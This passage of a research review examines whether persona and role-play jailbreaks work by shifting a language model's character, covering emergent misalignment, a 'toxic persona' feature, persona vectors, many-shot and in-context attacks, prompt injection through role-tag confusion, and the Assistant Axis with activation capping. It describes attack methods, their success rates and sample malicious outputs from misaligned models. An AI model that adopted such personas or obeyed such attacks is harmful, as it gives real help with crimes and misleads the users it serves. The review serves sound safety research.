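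The effect reaches many topics, but most answers can still be normal. Sturgeon and colleagues asked three such models from the Qwen and Llama families 24 open-ended questions. Between 6% and 12.6% of the answers were malicious, up from none before the fine-tuning.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers from any one field made GPT-4o malicious in others. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

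Some of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the training strengthens something the model already has. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as malicious as the ordinary one, so the effect isn't just safety training wearing off. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that training, o3-mini received only a score for each answer. A score carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad malice must be "easy to specify". The written reasoning of some of these models included the name of the character they were playing, such as a "bad boy" or the hero of a well-known role-play jailbreak. The effect was also easy to undo. After a model trained on insecure code had become malicious, 35 steps of training on correct health advice reduced its malicious answers to 0.5%.

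Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the malicious dispositions must already have been in the weights and that fine-tuning made them accessible. They reason that a few thousand flawed programs could not plausibly teach a model whom to invite to dinner, yet one misaligned model chose Hitler. This is a good argument about where the dispositions come from, but it doesn't settle whether a prompt alone can bring them out.

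Not every model responds this way, either. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, by Su and colleagues, reports almost no misalignment after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the OpenAI team's own incorrect advice. But Sturgeon and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-14B that was misaligned after training on bad medical advice, so the choice of model can't fully explain the conflicting results. Differences in training or in how answers were graded may explain them.

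### How the "toxic persona" feature was found

To see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. With a difference of means, researchers must decide in advance which property they want a direction for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations and rewrites each activation as a combination of very few of them:

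$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here h is the activation, b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each a is how active that direction is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but forces nearly all of the a's to be zero. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million directions, of which at most 64 could be active for any one token. Because so few are active together, each one often corresponds to something a person can recognise. Researchers call these directions features or latents. They come without labels, so people or other models have to work out what each one stands for from the texts that activate it.

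The team trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before post-training, and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose, averaged over nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious behaviour. The strongest of these ranked tenth for its rise in activity, so they call it latent 10.

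When the researchers steered GPT-4o towards latent 10, it answered like a comic-book villain and wished for control over everyone's lives. Steering misaligned models away from it made malicious answers rarer. In the main comparison, the latent's activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any well-behaved one. Artificially activating it in the original model made all of the incorrect advice easier to predict. Training rewards this, which is probably why fine-tuning increases the latent's activity.

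So an ordinary chat model does contain a direction that can make it malicious. It is less clear that this direction is a complete character. Steering with latent 10 led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, which came from steering with other features, and several of the ten features represented kinds of sarcasm. The team also steered with each feature as strongly as it could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, and there may be no prompt that activates latent 10 that strongly.

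Latent 10 can also be active in a model that behaves well. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the latent's activity rose substantially while the misalignment score stayed at zero. The same happened in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Wang and colleagues think this could serve as an early warning system, which is reasonable. But it also means that if a jailbreak activates the latent, we can't conclude from this that the model has turned malicious.

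### The jailbreak test

Wang and colleagues noticed that latent 10 responded strongly to jailbreak prompts in a large collection of real conversations. To test this more carefully, they took 15,000 jailbreak prompts from a public "in the wild" collection and 15,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They had o3-mini judge whether each prompt told the model to adopt an unusual, rule-breaking persona described in detail. They then measured how well latent 10's peak activity on each prompt identified the persona jailbreaks.

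They report the answer as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. For example, if three persona jailbreaks have peak activities of 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless prompts have 5 and 1, the jailbreak scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A measure that couldn't tell the groups apart would give 0.5, and a perfect one would give 1.

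Latent 10 scored 0.96 at separating persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts and 0.93 at separating them from other jailbreaks. The second score is more informative because harmless prompts differ from jailbreaks in many ways, including tone and subject, and a feature could pick up any of them. The other jailbreaks also try to get around the model's rules, so a feature that responded to rule-breaking in general should not have separated the two kinds so well. Prompt length may still explain part of the result, since a longer prompt gives a feature more chances to reach a high peak, and o3-mini screened for personas described in detail, which may favor longer prompts.

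The result shows that GPT-4o internally represents something distinctive about persona jailbreaks, and that this representation overlaps with what makes fine-tuned models malicious. The test covered only classification. The researchers did not measure whether GPT-4o complied with the prompts or whether latent 10 was more active for the ones that worked, and they did not suppress the feature to see if the model would then refuse.

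### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) chose a trait, such as evil, and wrote pairs of system prompts, one telling the model to show the trait and one telling it not to. The model answered the same questions under both prompts, including one about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers kept only answers that clearly showed or clearly lacked it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers, measured over the answer tokens.

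According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues extracted seven such vectors from two small open models. The main ones were for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes, and steering with them could produce or suppress those changes. Lu and colleagues later applied the same method to 240 traits.

Persona vectors are computed from activations during the model's reply, whereas Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction before the model had written anything. A high projection onto a persona vector during a reply can therefore reflect the malicious words the model has already written as well as whatever led it to write them.

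The standard method also works only if the model gives malicious answers when instructed to in a system prompt. Chen and colleagues got enough of these answers from ordinary chat models to build a vector, so a prompt can call up a malicious manner in some ordinary models. But getting a model to give a bad answer to a harmless question, such as advising someone to keep a neighbour's cash, is easier than jailbreaking it, which means getting it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

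Other models comply even less. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model refused to produce evil answers whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so they had no such answers to average. They instead extracted the vector from a publicly available variant that had been fine-tuned to ignore consent and honesty, then added it to the original model. At the most effective layer, the original model's answers averaged 61.6 out of 100 for evil. It still often refused, and in those cases its written reasoning started towards harmful content and then turned back.

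If the result holds, gpt-oss-20b has an evil direction that steering can use but a straightforward prompt cannot. That would be direct evidence that a model can contain the material for a persona without being open to a prompt that calls it up. However, Zeng and colleagues did not test steering with random vectors of the same size, so part of the effect could come from disturbing the model in general.

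In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied how early this material forms, using published intermediate versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B. A partly trained model can't follow a system prompt, so they described a character called Alex who means to cause harm and had the model continue with what Alex would do. They could extract a working evil vector after 0.22% of pretraining. Early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although post-training had weakened their effect. On a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chat version.

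OLMo therefore had a usable evil direction long before anyone trained it to be an assistant, which fits the persona selection model well.

### What happens when the character is trained in

Su and colleagues come closest to testing whether a prompt can bring out a malicious character. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the voice of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers. They then tried "persona-aligned jailbreaks", which are framed to suit the character, for example by appealing to the evil character's sense of being above moral rules. The test used 100 malicious instructions, and an attack counted as a success only if the reply contained usable harmful content. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

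| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to the character | 76 | 56 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned to the character | 81 | 45 | 81 |

The same prompts that worked 45–81% of the time on the fine-tuned models almost never worked on the originals. Su and colleagues argue that the prompts activate a character the model has learned, and the figures are consistent with that. But the researchers had just trained that character into the models. If every model already contained an unsafe persona that a suitable prompt could call up, the original models should have complied more than 1% of the time.

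However, Su and colleagues deliberately avoided the usual vocabulary of role play, so their 0–1% result is not evidence about prompts that openly assign a criminal role. Explicit role play worked on GPT-4 in tests by Wei and colleagues, and it may call up something that a suggestive framing does not.

Fine-tuning might also have weakened the models' refusals in general, with the character playing no part. The comparison in the table lacks the obvious control, models fine-tuned on harmless answers. In a further experiment, Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 normal answers without it. Persona-aligned prompts succeeded 44–95% of the time with the trigger, but the models still refused 92–97% of harmful requests without it, so training had not simply weakened their refusals in general. However, a model could learn to respond this way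 to the trigger out of habit, without drawing on any character from pretraining.

Su and colleagues also measured the fine-tuned Qwen model's activations, which pointed further along the evil persona vector during successful jailbreaks than during direct requests that failed. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it averages over the tokens of the replies, so it compares harmful answers with refusals. A harmful answer's activations would probably point further along the vector than a refusal's, whatever had caused the answer. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as "correlational rather than causal".

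### Representing a character and adopting one

A more basic problem with all the results for jailbreak prompts is that a feature that becomes active on a persona prompt may represent the character described there, even if the model has not adopted that character. A model has to represent a villain to understand a description of one, whether it then plays the part, summarises the description or refuses to engage.

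Some evidence suggests that latent 10 works at least partly in this way. The pretraining texts that activate it most include a news item about awards for sexist remarks and a passage in which captured wartime airmen joke about their attacks. In real chats, it activates on offensive passages that users have pasted in. The pretraining examples are ambiguous, because a base model predicting the next word of a quotation is in some sense speaking as the person quoted. The pasted passages are stronger evidence, because the chat model is only reading them.

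In the Alex experiment, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil vectors from dialogues in which the model wrote Alex's lines, and compared them with the vectors from third-person descriptions. In dialogues, the vector from descriptions raised the evil score by 21.5 points out of 100, and the vector from dialogues raised it by 18.8. So a direction that the model uses to describe a malicious person also makes it speak like one. If describing and playing a character share a direction, we can't tell from activity along that direction which of the two the model is doing.

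*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B when it answered as itself, played a role, and wrote a story. Features that bring out the assistant remained partly active during role play, but during story writing they were absent from the middle and late layers the researchers examined. This suggests that a model playing a role keeps much of the assistant and adds the role to it. The four roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and none of them faced a harmful request, so a criminal role might give a different result.

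A model can also describe its character accurately without acting on it. *ANIMASK* (2026) studied role play in simulated story worlds and found characters that described their persona accurately in interviews but made the same decisions the model made without the persona. Across 546 character-model pairs, how accurately the model portrayed the character was almost unrelated to how much the persona changed its decisions. This is partly because the model's default choice already suited the persona about 75% of the time.

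Sturgeon and colleagues used a behavioural test of how far a model has adopted a persona. They inserted a false statement into the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, and then expressed doubt about it. A Llama model with emergent misalignment maintained such statements 56% of the time and used them in its reasoning on later questions 82% of the time. The rates were 14.2% and 34.5% for models fine-tuned to play historical figures, which were tested on falsehoods the figure would have believed. These models often retracted the statement while staying in character. The two kinds of model seem to differ in how deeply they adopt a persona, and it would be useful to know which kind a jailbroken model resembles.

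The most direct way to distinguish the two possibilities would be to change the relevant feature while a jailbreak prompt is running, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Su and colleagues did. Researchers could suppress latent 10 during persona jailbreaks that normally succeed. If the model then refused, the feature would be necessary for the attack. Suppressing it everywhere could stop the model from understanding the prompt, so they should suppress it only from the end of the user's turn onwards, where the model prepares and writes its reply. They should also suppress unrelated features of similar strength for comparison, and check that the model can still describe the villain.

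The reverse experiment would be to send a harmful request without a persona prompt and raise latent 10 to the level that such a prompt produces. If the model answered, we would know that a shift of this size is enough to make it comply. The steering that turned GPT-4o into a comic villain can't show this, because it was much stronger.

To help interpret both results, researchers could give the model the same description of a villain and ask it either to become the villain or to list the villain's faults. A feature that only represents the character should be about equally active in both cases when the model begins its reply. If the model adopts the character, the feature should be more active when the model is asked to become the villain, and the model's answers to later harmless questions should also change.

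## Can a few harmful examples in a prompt change the character a model plays?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers can make a model malicious on unrelated topics. An attacker who can only write prompts can't change the weights, but can put bad answers in the prompt. SelfCipher contained three unsafe demonstrations, and without them it had almost no effect on GPT-4. This result supports the persona account only if demonstrations can change a model's character, but the model might instead be copying them.

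### Copying a pattern or inferring a character

Models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), researchers first demonstrated this with GPT-3. Copying unsafe demonstrations would be another case of in-context learning, with no change of character.

The examples could also give the model evidence about who is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that inferring a speaker's persona makes the next words easier to predict, so pretraining may teach models to do it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) argued that models learn from examples by inferring the hidden concept they share. *PICLe* (2024) applied this idea to characters, as the persona selection model later did.

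Suppose there are two candidate characters, Careful and Reckless, and the model starts with a weight of 98% on Careful. The prompt shows an assistant giving bad financial advice. Reckless would give such an answer 80% of the time and Careful 10% of the time, so each example multiplies the odds of Reckless by eight. After three examples, the odds are

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^3 \approx 10.4$$

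The weight on Reckless has gone from 2% to 14%, then 57%, then 91%. Now a user asks about a quarrel with a friend. If Reckless answers half of such questions badly and Careful answers none badly, the chance of a bad answer has risen from 1% to 46%, although no example mentioned friendship. A model that had only learned to give bad financial advice would answer this question as well as before.

Harmful behavior that spreads to unrelated questions therefore suggests that the persona has changed, but does not prove it. A model could also follow a general pattern, such as "always recommend the riskiest option", on almost any question without taking on a character.

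### Eight pieces of reckless advice

Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported that examples in a prompt can produce emergent misalignment without fine-tuning. They explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that such prompts combine exposure to harmful text with a layout that encourages the model to continue it.

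To test whether the presentation of harmful examples matters, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. One version presented them as an assistant's answers to users, with an open slot for the next answer. The other presented the same text as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions on many subjects, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers were coherent but misaligned. With the financial advice, 30.6% of answers were coherent but misaligned in the assistant version and 0.6% in the document version. With the sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%.

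Some of the 64 questions were about money or physical risk, so the researchers also looked at 35 that were unrelated to either. The model still gave misaligned answers to 28.6% of these after the financial advice demonstrations and 31.4% after the sports ones, so it had clearly learned something more general than how to give bad advice on those subjects. In a further set of questions, it told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home.

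A further experiment presented one set of financial advice in several ways.

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue its style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue their style | 68.0 |

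When the documents contained safe advice, the same instruction produced no misaligned answers, so the effect needed both harmful content and some invitation to continue it. A written description of a misaligned persona, without any examples, also produced misaligned answers, at rates of 68.8% for finance and 42.2% for sports.

These results count against narrow copying, but Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction following would also explain why both parts were necessary. A model told to continue a reckless style will be reckless if it obeys. The plain demonstrations are better evidence for a change of character because they contained no such instruction, although the model may still have inferred that the user wanted similar responses.

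The researchers also did not find a cause inside the open model gpt-oss-20b. They identified a direction in its activations that tracked the combination of harmful content and an instruction to continue it. Steering against this direction did not reduce misaligned answers more reliably than steering with random directions, and steering towards it did not produce misaligned answers. The direction may therefore accompany the behaviour without causing it.

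The effect also varied between models, and many did not show it. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial demonstrations, and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller test. Most of the open Qwen and Mistral models refused or became incoherent, even with as many as 128 examples.

Open models can react more strongly when the examples are openly evil. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed four open models eight evil answers to open-ended questions, then gave them ordinary requests from a public chat collection. The replies averaged 17.5 on a scale of evil from 0 to 100. The average was 27.7 for the same models after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 49.9 for the original models with a system prompt telling them to be evil. But the eight examples already showed a broadly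 malicious assistant, so it is less surprising that the malice carried over to other subjects.

Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning does something different from a prompt. The fine-tuned models were most evil on requests whose activations lay close to those of the training data, while the prompted models showed no consistent tendency. However, the comparison measured distance from the insecure code even for the prompted models, which never saw that code, so there was little reason for the distance to predict their behaviour. Distance from the eight demonstrations would have been a fairer measure for them.

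### Harmless examples that imply a bad character

Copying is a poor explanation for a change in character when the examples contain nothing harmful to copy. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) filled prompts with questions and answers about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, habits and favourite music. Each answer was harmless and did not name him. With about six of these facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler, and with 15 it did so nearly every time.

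Its average alignment score on 38 other questions, about subjects such as ethics, daily life and AI, also fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. GPT-4.1 took on the identity too, but its alignment fell less. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues infer that the examples must point to a coherent character the model knows from pretraining.

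This is the best evidence here that a prompt can make a model infer a character and behave accordingly, but it doesn't show that the character has replaced the assistant. When a reader tried something similar, Llama's output included a remark that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone. The researchers replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction by examples is "largely role-play". Sturgeon and colleagues also tried biographical examples of this kind on the same Llama model. As with their system prompts, the model's internal representation of truth barely changed.

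A model that knowingly plays a villain still harms the victim if it gives real help with a crime. Whether the model was acting matters for explaining its behavior, though, because a shallow role may leave much of the assistant active, including its tendency to refuse.

### Does adding examples strengthen the effect?

In 2024, Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with many unsafe demonstrations. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports that they found a power law across several models and kinds of attack. They measured the negative logarithm of a harmful answer's probability, which is higher when the answer is less likely. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of examples reduces this figure by the same proportion. If the first doubling took it from 10 to 8, the next would take it to 6.4.

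*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models this as a change in belief. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples in which an assistant said whether it would make a given statement, always answering as one chosen character, such as a psychopath, would. Half of the in-character answers were yes and half were no, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating one word. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an in-character answer followed an S-shaped curve. It changed little at first, rose suddenly, then levelled off.

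They fitted the curve with an equation for the log odds of the target character:

$$\log \text{odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here b is the model's starting belief, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of any steering towards the character. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because α lies between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data left out of the fit.

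The equation fits the results well, but that doesn't show that the model was inferring a character. Bigelow and colleagues got similar curves when the examples taught the model to swap the labels in a test of whether financial news was positive, neutral or negative, which doesn't involve a persona. The equation describes how examples build up support for a rule or concept, which may or may not be a character.

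More examples do not always produce broader misalignment. In a test using reckless financial advice, Liu and colleagues found that Gemini gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time with two, four or eight demonstrations, but only 7.8% of the time with 64. Refusals became more common as the prompt grew. The model may have recognised the long run of reckless answers as an attack, but the test used only one set of examples, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effects of their content or the prompt's length.

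### Mistaking who is speaking

Demonstrations often look like the assistant's earlier replies, although the user wrote them, and a model might mistake them for its own. Chat systems use role tags to mark whether each piece of text comes from the system prompt, the user, the assistant, the assistant's private reasoning, or a tool such as a web browser. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied whether models keep track of these tags. In a prompt injection, a model treats text from a source with little authority, such as a web page, as if it came from a more trusted one.

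In real conversations, tags and style are correlated, so a probe trained on them could learn either. Ye and colleagues took ordinary web text, wrapped the same passages in each of the five kinds of tag, and trained a linear probe to identify the tag around a token from that token's activation. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the probe could only learn how the tags affected the activations.

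The researchers tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In a wider test on four open models, text written by users still registered as user text 76–88% of the time after the researchers had labelled it as tool output, so the results mostly followed style when style and tags conflicted.

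Text that imitated a model's private reasoning got six OpenAI models to answer harmful requests about 60% of the time on average, and absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. Rewording the text to remove its characteristic style reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. Across the original and reworded versions, attacks succeeded 9% of the time when the probe measured the least confusion and 90% when it measured the most.

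Confusion about who wrote a passage is different from adopting a new character. A model that mistakes a forged passage for its own conclusion could comply because it relies on that conclusion, while remaining the usual careful assistant. It should be careful again on the next request if the forged passage is gone. A model that has adopted a reckless character may correctly identify who wrote everything in the prompt, but it should be reckless about other things too. Ye and colleagues did not test whether recklessness spread in this way.

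However, if a model mistakes unsafe demonstrations for its own past answers, they become evidence about its own character. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this by presenting the harmful answers either as the model's earlier replies or as a tool's output, followed by the same instruction to continue the pattern. With the financial advice, Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time when the harmful answers appeared as its own replies and 44.8% when they appeared as tool output. For Grok, the rates were 35.2% and 1.0%.

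Gemini therefore did not have to mistake the answers for its own to be affected by them. Grok apparently did distinguish text by its source, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that style outweighs tags. Ye and colleagues did not probe Grok, however. Without the instruction, neither model exceeded 4.8%, even when the harmful answers appeared as its own replies.

### Why an attack might need both a role and examples

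Gemini's results may help explain why SelfCipher depends on both its role text and its demonstrations. Gemini also stayed safe when given harmful documents alone or when told to continue safe ones, but not when told to continue harmful ones. SelfCipher's role text may similarly have led the model to treat the demonstrations as behaviour to continue.

The claim about a code can't have worked only by inviting GPT-4 to follow the examples. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the name of the code with "English", any such invitation remained, but GPT-4 became safe again.

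Bigelow and colleagues found that steering a model towards a character shifts the curve, so the model needs fewer examples. A role or a claim about a code might do the same by changing the starting belief. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 in their equation, and no steering, the log odds reach zero when the square root of N is 4. The model therefore needs 16 examples to have an even chance of playing the character. If the role text adds 2.5 to the log odds, the square root of N need only reach 1.5, so three examples are more than enough. The probability would be about 9% with three examples alone and about 18% with the role text alone.

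Bigelow and colleagues added vectors to the activations, though, and did not test whether a sentence about a role has the same effect. Researchers could test this by varying the number of demonstrations, with and without the role text. If the role text only changes the model's starting belief, it should shift the curve to the left without changing its shape. If it changes how the model uses the demonstrations, the curve should also become steeper.

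The experiments on broad misalignment also provide limited evidence about jailbreaks, because they mostly counted bad answers to harmless questions, which the models had no particular reason to refuse. Reckless advice about moving abroad shows that the examples affected answers outside finance, but a model that gives such advice might still refuse to help with a crime.

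## Do role-play attacks work by moving a model away from its assistant persona?

Testing the persona account of jailbreaks requires harmful requests and a measure of the model's persona while it answers them. Lu and colleagues had both in their January 2026 study. They found a direction that separates the assistant from other characters, named it the Assistant Axis, and pushed models along it during role-play attacks.

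### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude's help, they created 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and oracle, and five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations over the tokens of the in-character answers to get a vector for each role.

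To see how the characters differ inside a model, they ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors. This finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were towards one end of the first component, and roles such as consultant and reviewer were towards the other.

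The researchers also located the model's ordinary answers, given as itself, on each component. On the first component, these answers lay only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role, compared with 27–50% on each of the next nine. The characters in these models therefore differ most in how closely they resemble the assistant.

The axis is the average activation over the model's ordinary answers minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. It points in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend using this difference of means for other models, where the first component might be unrelated to the assistant.

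This definition does not involve harm. The far end of the axis represents an average of many roles, including angels and healers as well as demons and saboteurs. By contrast, researchers selected the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o because it controlled malicious behaviour.

Steering along the axis changes how the model identifies itself. When Qwen played an economist and the researchers asked where it came from, its answer was normally that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, its answer was that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, poetic prose, whatever the role.

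Steering along the axis also affects base models, which have had no assistant training. When the researchers steered two of them towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. This fits the persona selection model.

### What the role-play prompts did

The attacks came from an earlier study, *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to invent characters who would go along with various kinds of misuse and to write prompts assigning those characters to a model. Across 43 categories of harm, these prompts raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5% in GPT-4 and from 1.4% to 61.0% in Claude 2. They worked least well on Vicuna-33B, the smallest model in the study, where 35.9% of answers were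 harmful.

Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of a character prompt and a question from this dataset. Their three models gave harmful answers to 65.3–88.5% of the pairs. Without the character prompts, the rates were only 0.5–4.5%.

This comparison exaggerates how well role play overcomes refusals, because many of the questions are harmless on their own. One question in Shah and colleagues' study is how someone might spread their perspective widely. After a prompt that makes the model a propagandist, the question becomes a request for propaganda techniques. Without the prompt, there is nothing to refuse, and a harmful answer is unlikely. Other questions, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack, are harmful on their own.

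The rates therefore combine two effects. Some character prompts got the model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused, and others changed the question's meaning. Only the first kind are jailbreaks in the strict sense. To separate the effects, researchers could state each question's harmful meaning outright and compare the answers with and without a character.

### Steering back towards the assistant

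Lu and colleagues next steered the models towards the assistant persona while the character prompts were in place. Harmful answers became much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually still answered the question, but harmlessly. For example, Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses when it played an eco-extremist without steering. After steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

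This result is expected if steering restores the assistant persona, since a model in that persona would give a harmless answer to an ambiguous question. But it is weak evidence about refusal, because many of the questions could be answered harmlessly.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) ran a more informative test in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, using a benchmark of requests that are harmful even without a character. They rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B from 30 roles and 50 questions, and their English version had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one. They then put a well-known role-play jailbreak before 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages other than English. Qwen gave clear and useful help 51.1% of the time without steering and 22.9% with strong steering towards the assistant, so the effect is not confined to ambiguous questions.

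Steering away from the assistant persona had a much smaller effect. It raised Qwen's rate from 51.1% to 57.7% in this test, and Lu and colleagues also found only a slight increase. Perhaps the role-play prompt had already moved the models most of the way. Both studies used such a prompt when steering in this direction, so they don't show that leaving the assistant persona alone would make a model answer a harmful request.

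It is also somewhat unclear what the steering towards the assistant interrupted. Lu and colleagues added the vector at every token, including those of the character prompt, so it could have changed how the model read the character's description as well as whether the model adopted the character.

### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every reply, including those that need no correction, and so risks making the model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection onto the axis falls below a set floor τ:

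$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto it. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 4, an activation of (1, −3) becomes (4, −3), while (5, −3) stays as it is.

The researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, setting the floor near the typical value for the ordinary assistant. Harmful answers to the character prompts fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its own summary of the research. Scores did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on prompts from the same dataset, so the reduction could be smaller on new attacks.

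A floor set in English also works badly in other languages. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each of 31 languages and found that cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, Qwen's ordinary assistant answers fell below the English floor on average, so capping would alter replies that had nothing wrong with them.

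Cutting the original rates by 60% would still leave harmful answers to about 26–35% of the prompts, many times the rate when the questions are asked alone. If role play worked only by moving a model along this axis, holding the model at the assistant's usual position should have removed nearly all of the effect. The movement is part of the cause in these models, but apparently not all of it.

Some harmful answers may have remained because capping covered only some of the layers, and the others could still carry information about the character. Another possible reason is that personas differ in more ways than their distance from the assistant. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to capture 70% of the variation among the role vectors. If the second entry in the numerical example stood for malice, the capped model would be as malicious as before, because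 capping left that entry at −3.

The remaining answers might also involve no change of persona. The character prompts contain instructions on how to behave, and the model might follow them while still being the assistant, as the competing-objectives account predicts. Researchers could test this by measuring the evil persona vector just before the model begins its reply to the prompts that still succeed under capping. A high value would suggest that the persona had changed in a way the axis doesn't capture, though the model could also be representing the villain in the prompt without becoming one. A normal value would favour the instruction-following explanation.

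### Angels and demons

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's distance from the assistant predicts later harm. In the first turn, they gave the model one of the 275 roles and one of 10 opening questions, which were unrelated to the role or to what followed. In the second turn, they asked a harmful question, testing 440 of these after each of the 2,750 openings. They measured the projection during the first answer, so the wording of a harmful answer could not have influenced it. In Su and colleagues' comparison, it could have.

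The model gave harmful answers in the second turn more often when its first answer lay further from the assistant end of the axis. The correlation had an absolute value between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance along the axis accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in harm. First answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Further away, the rate varied widely by role. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers.

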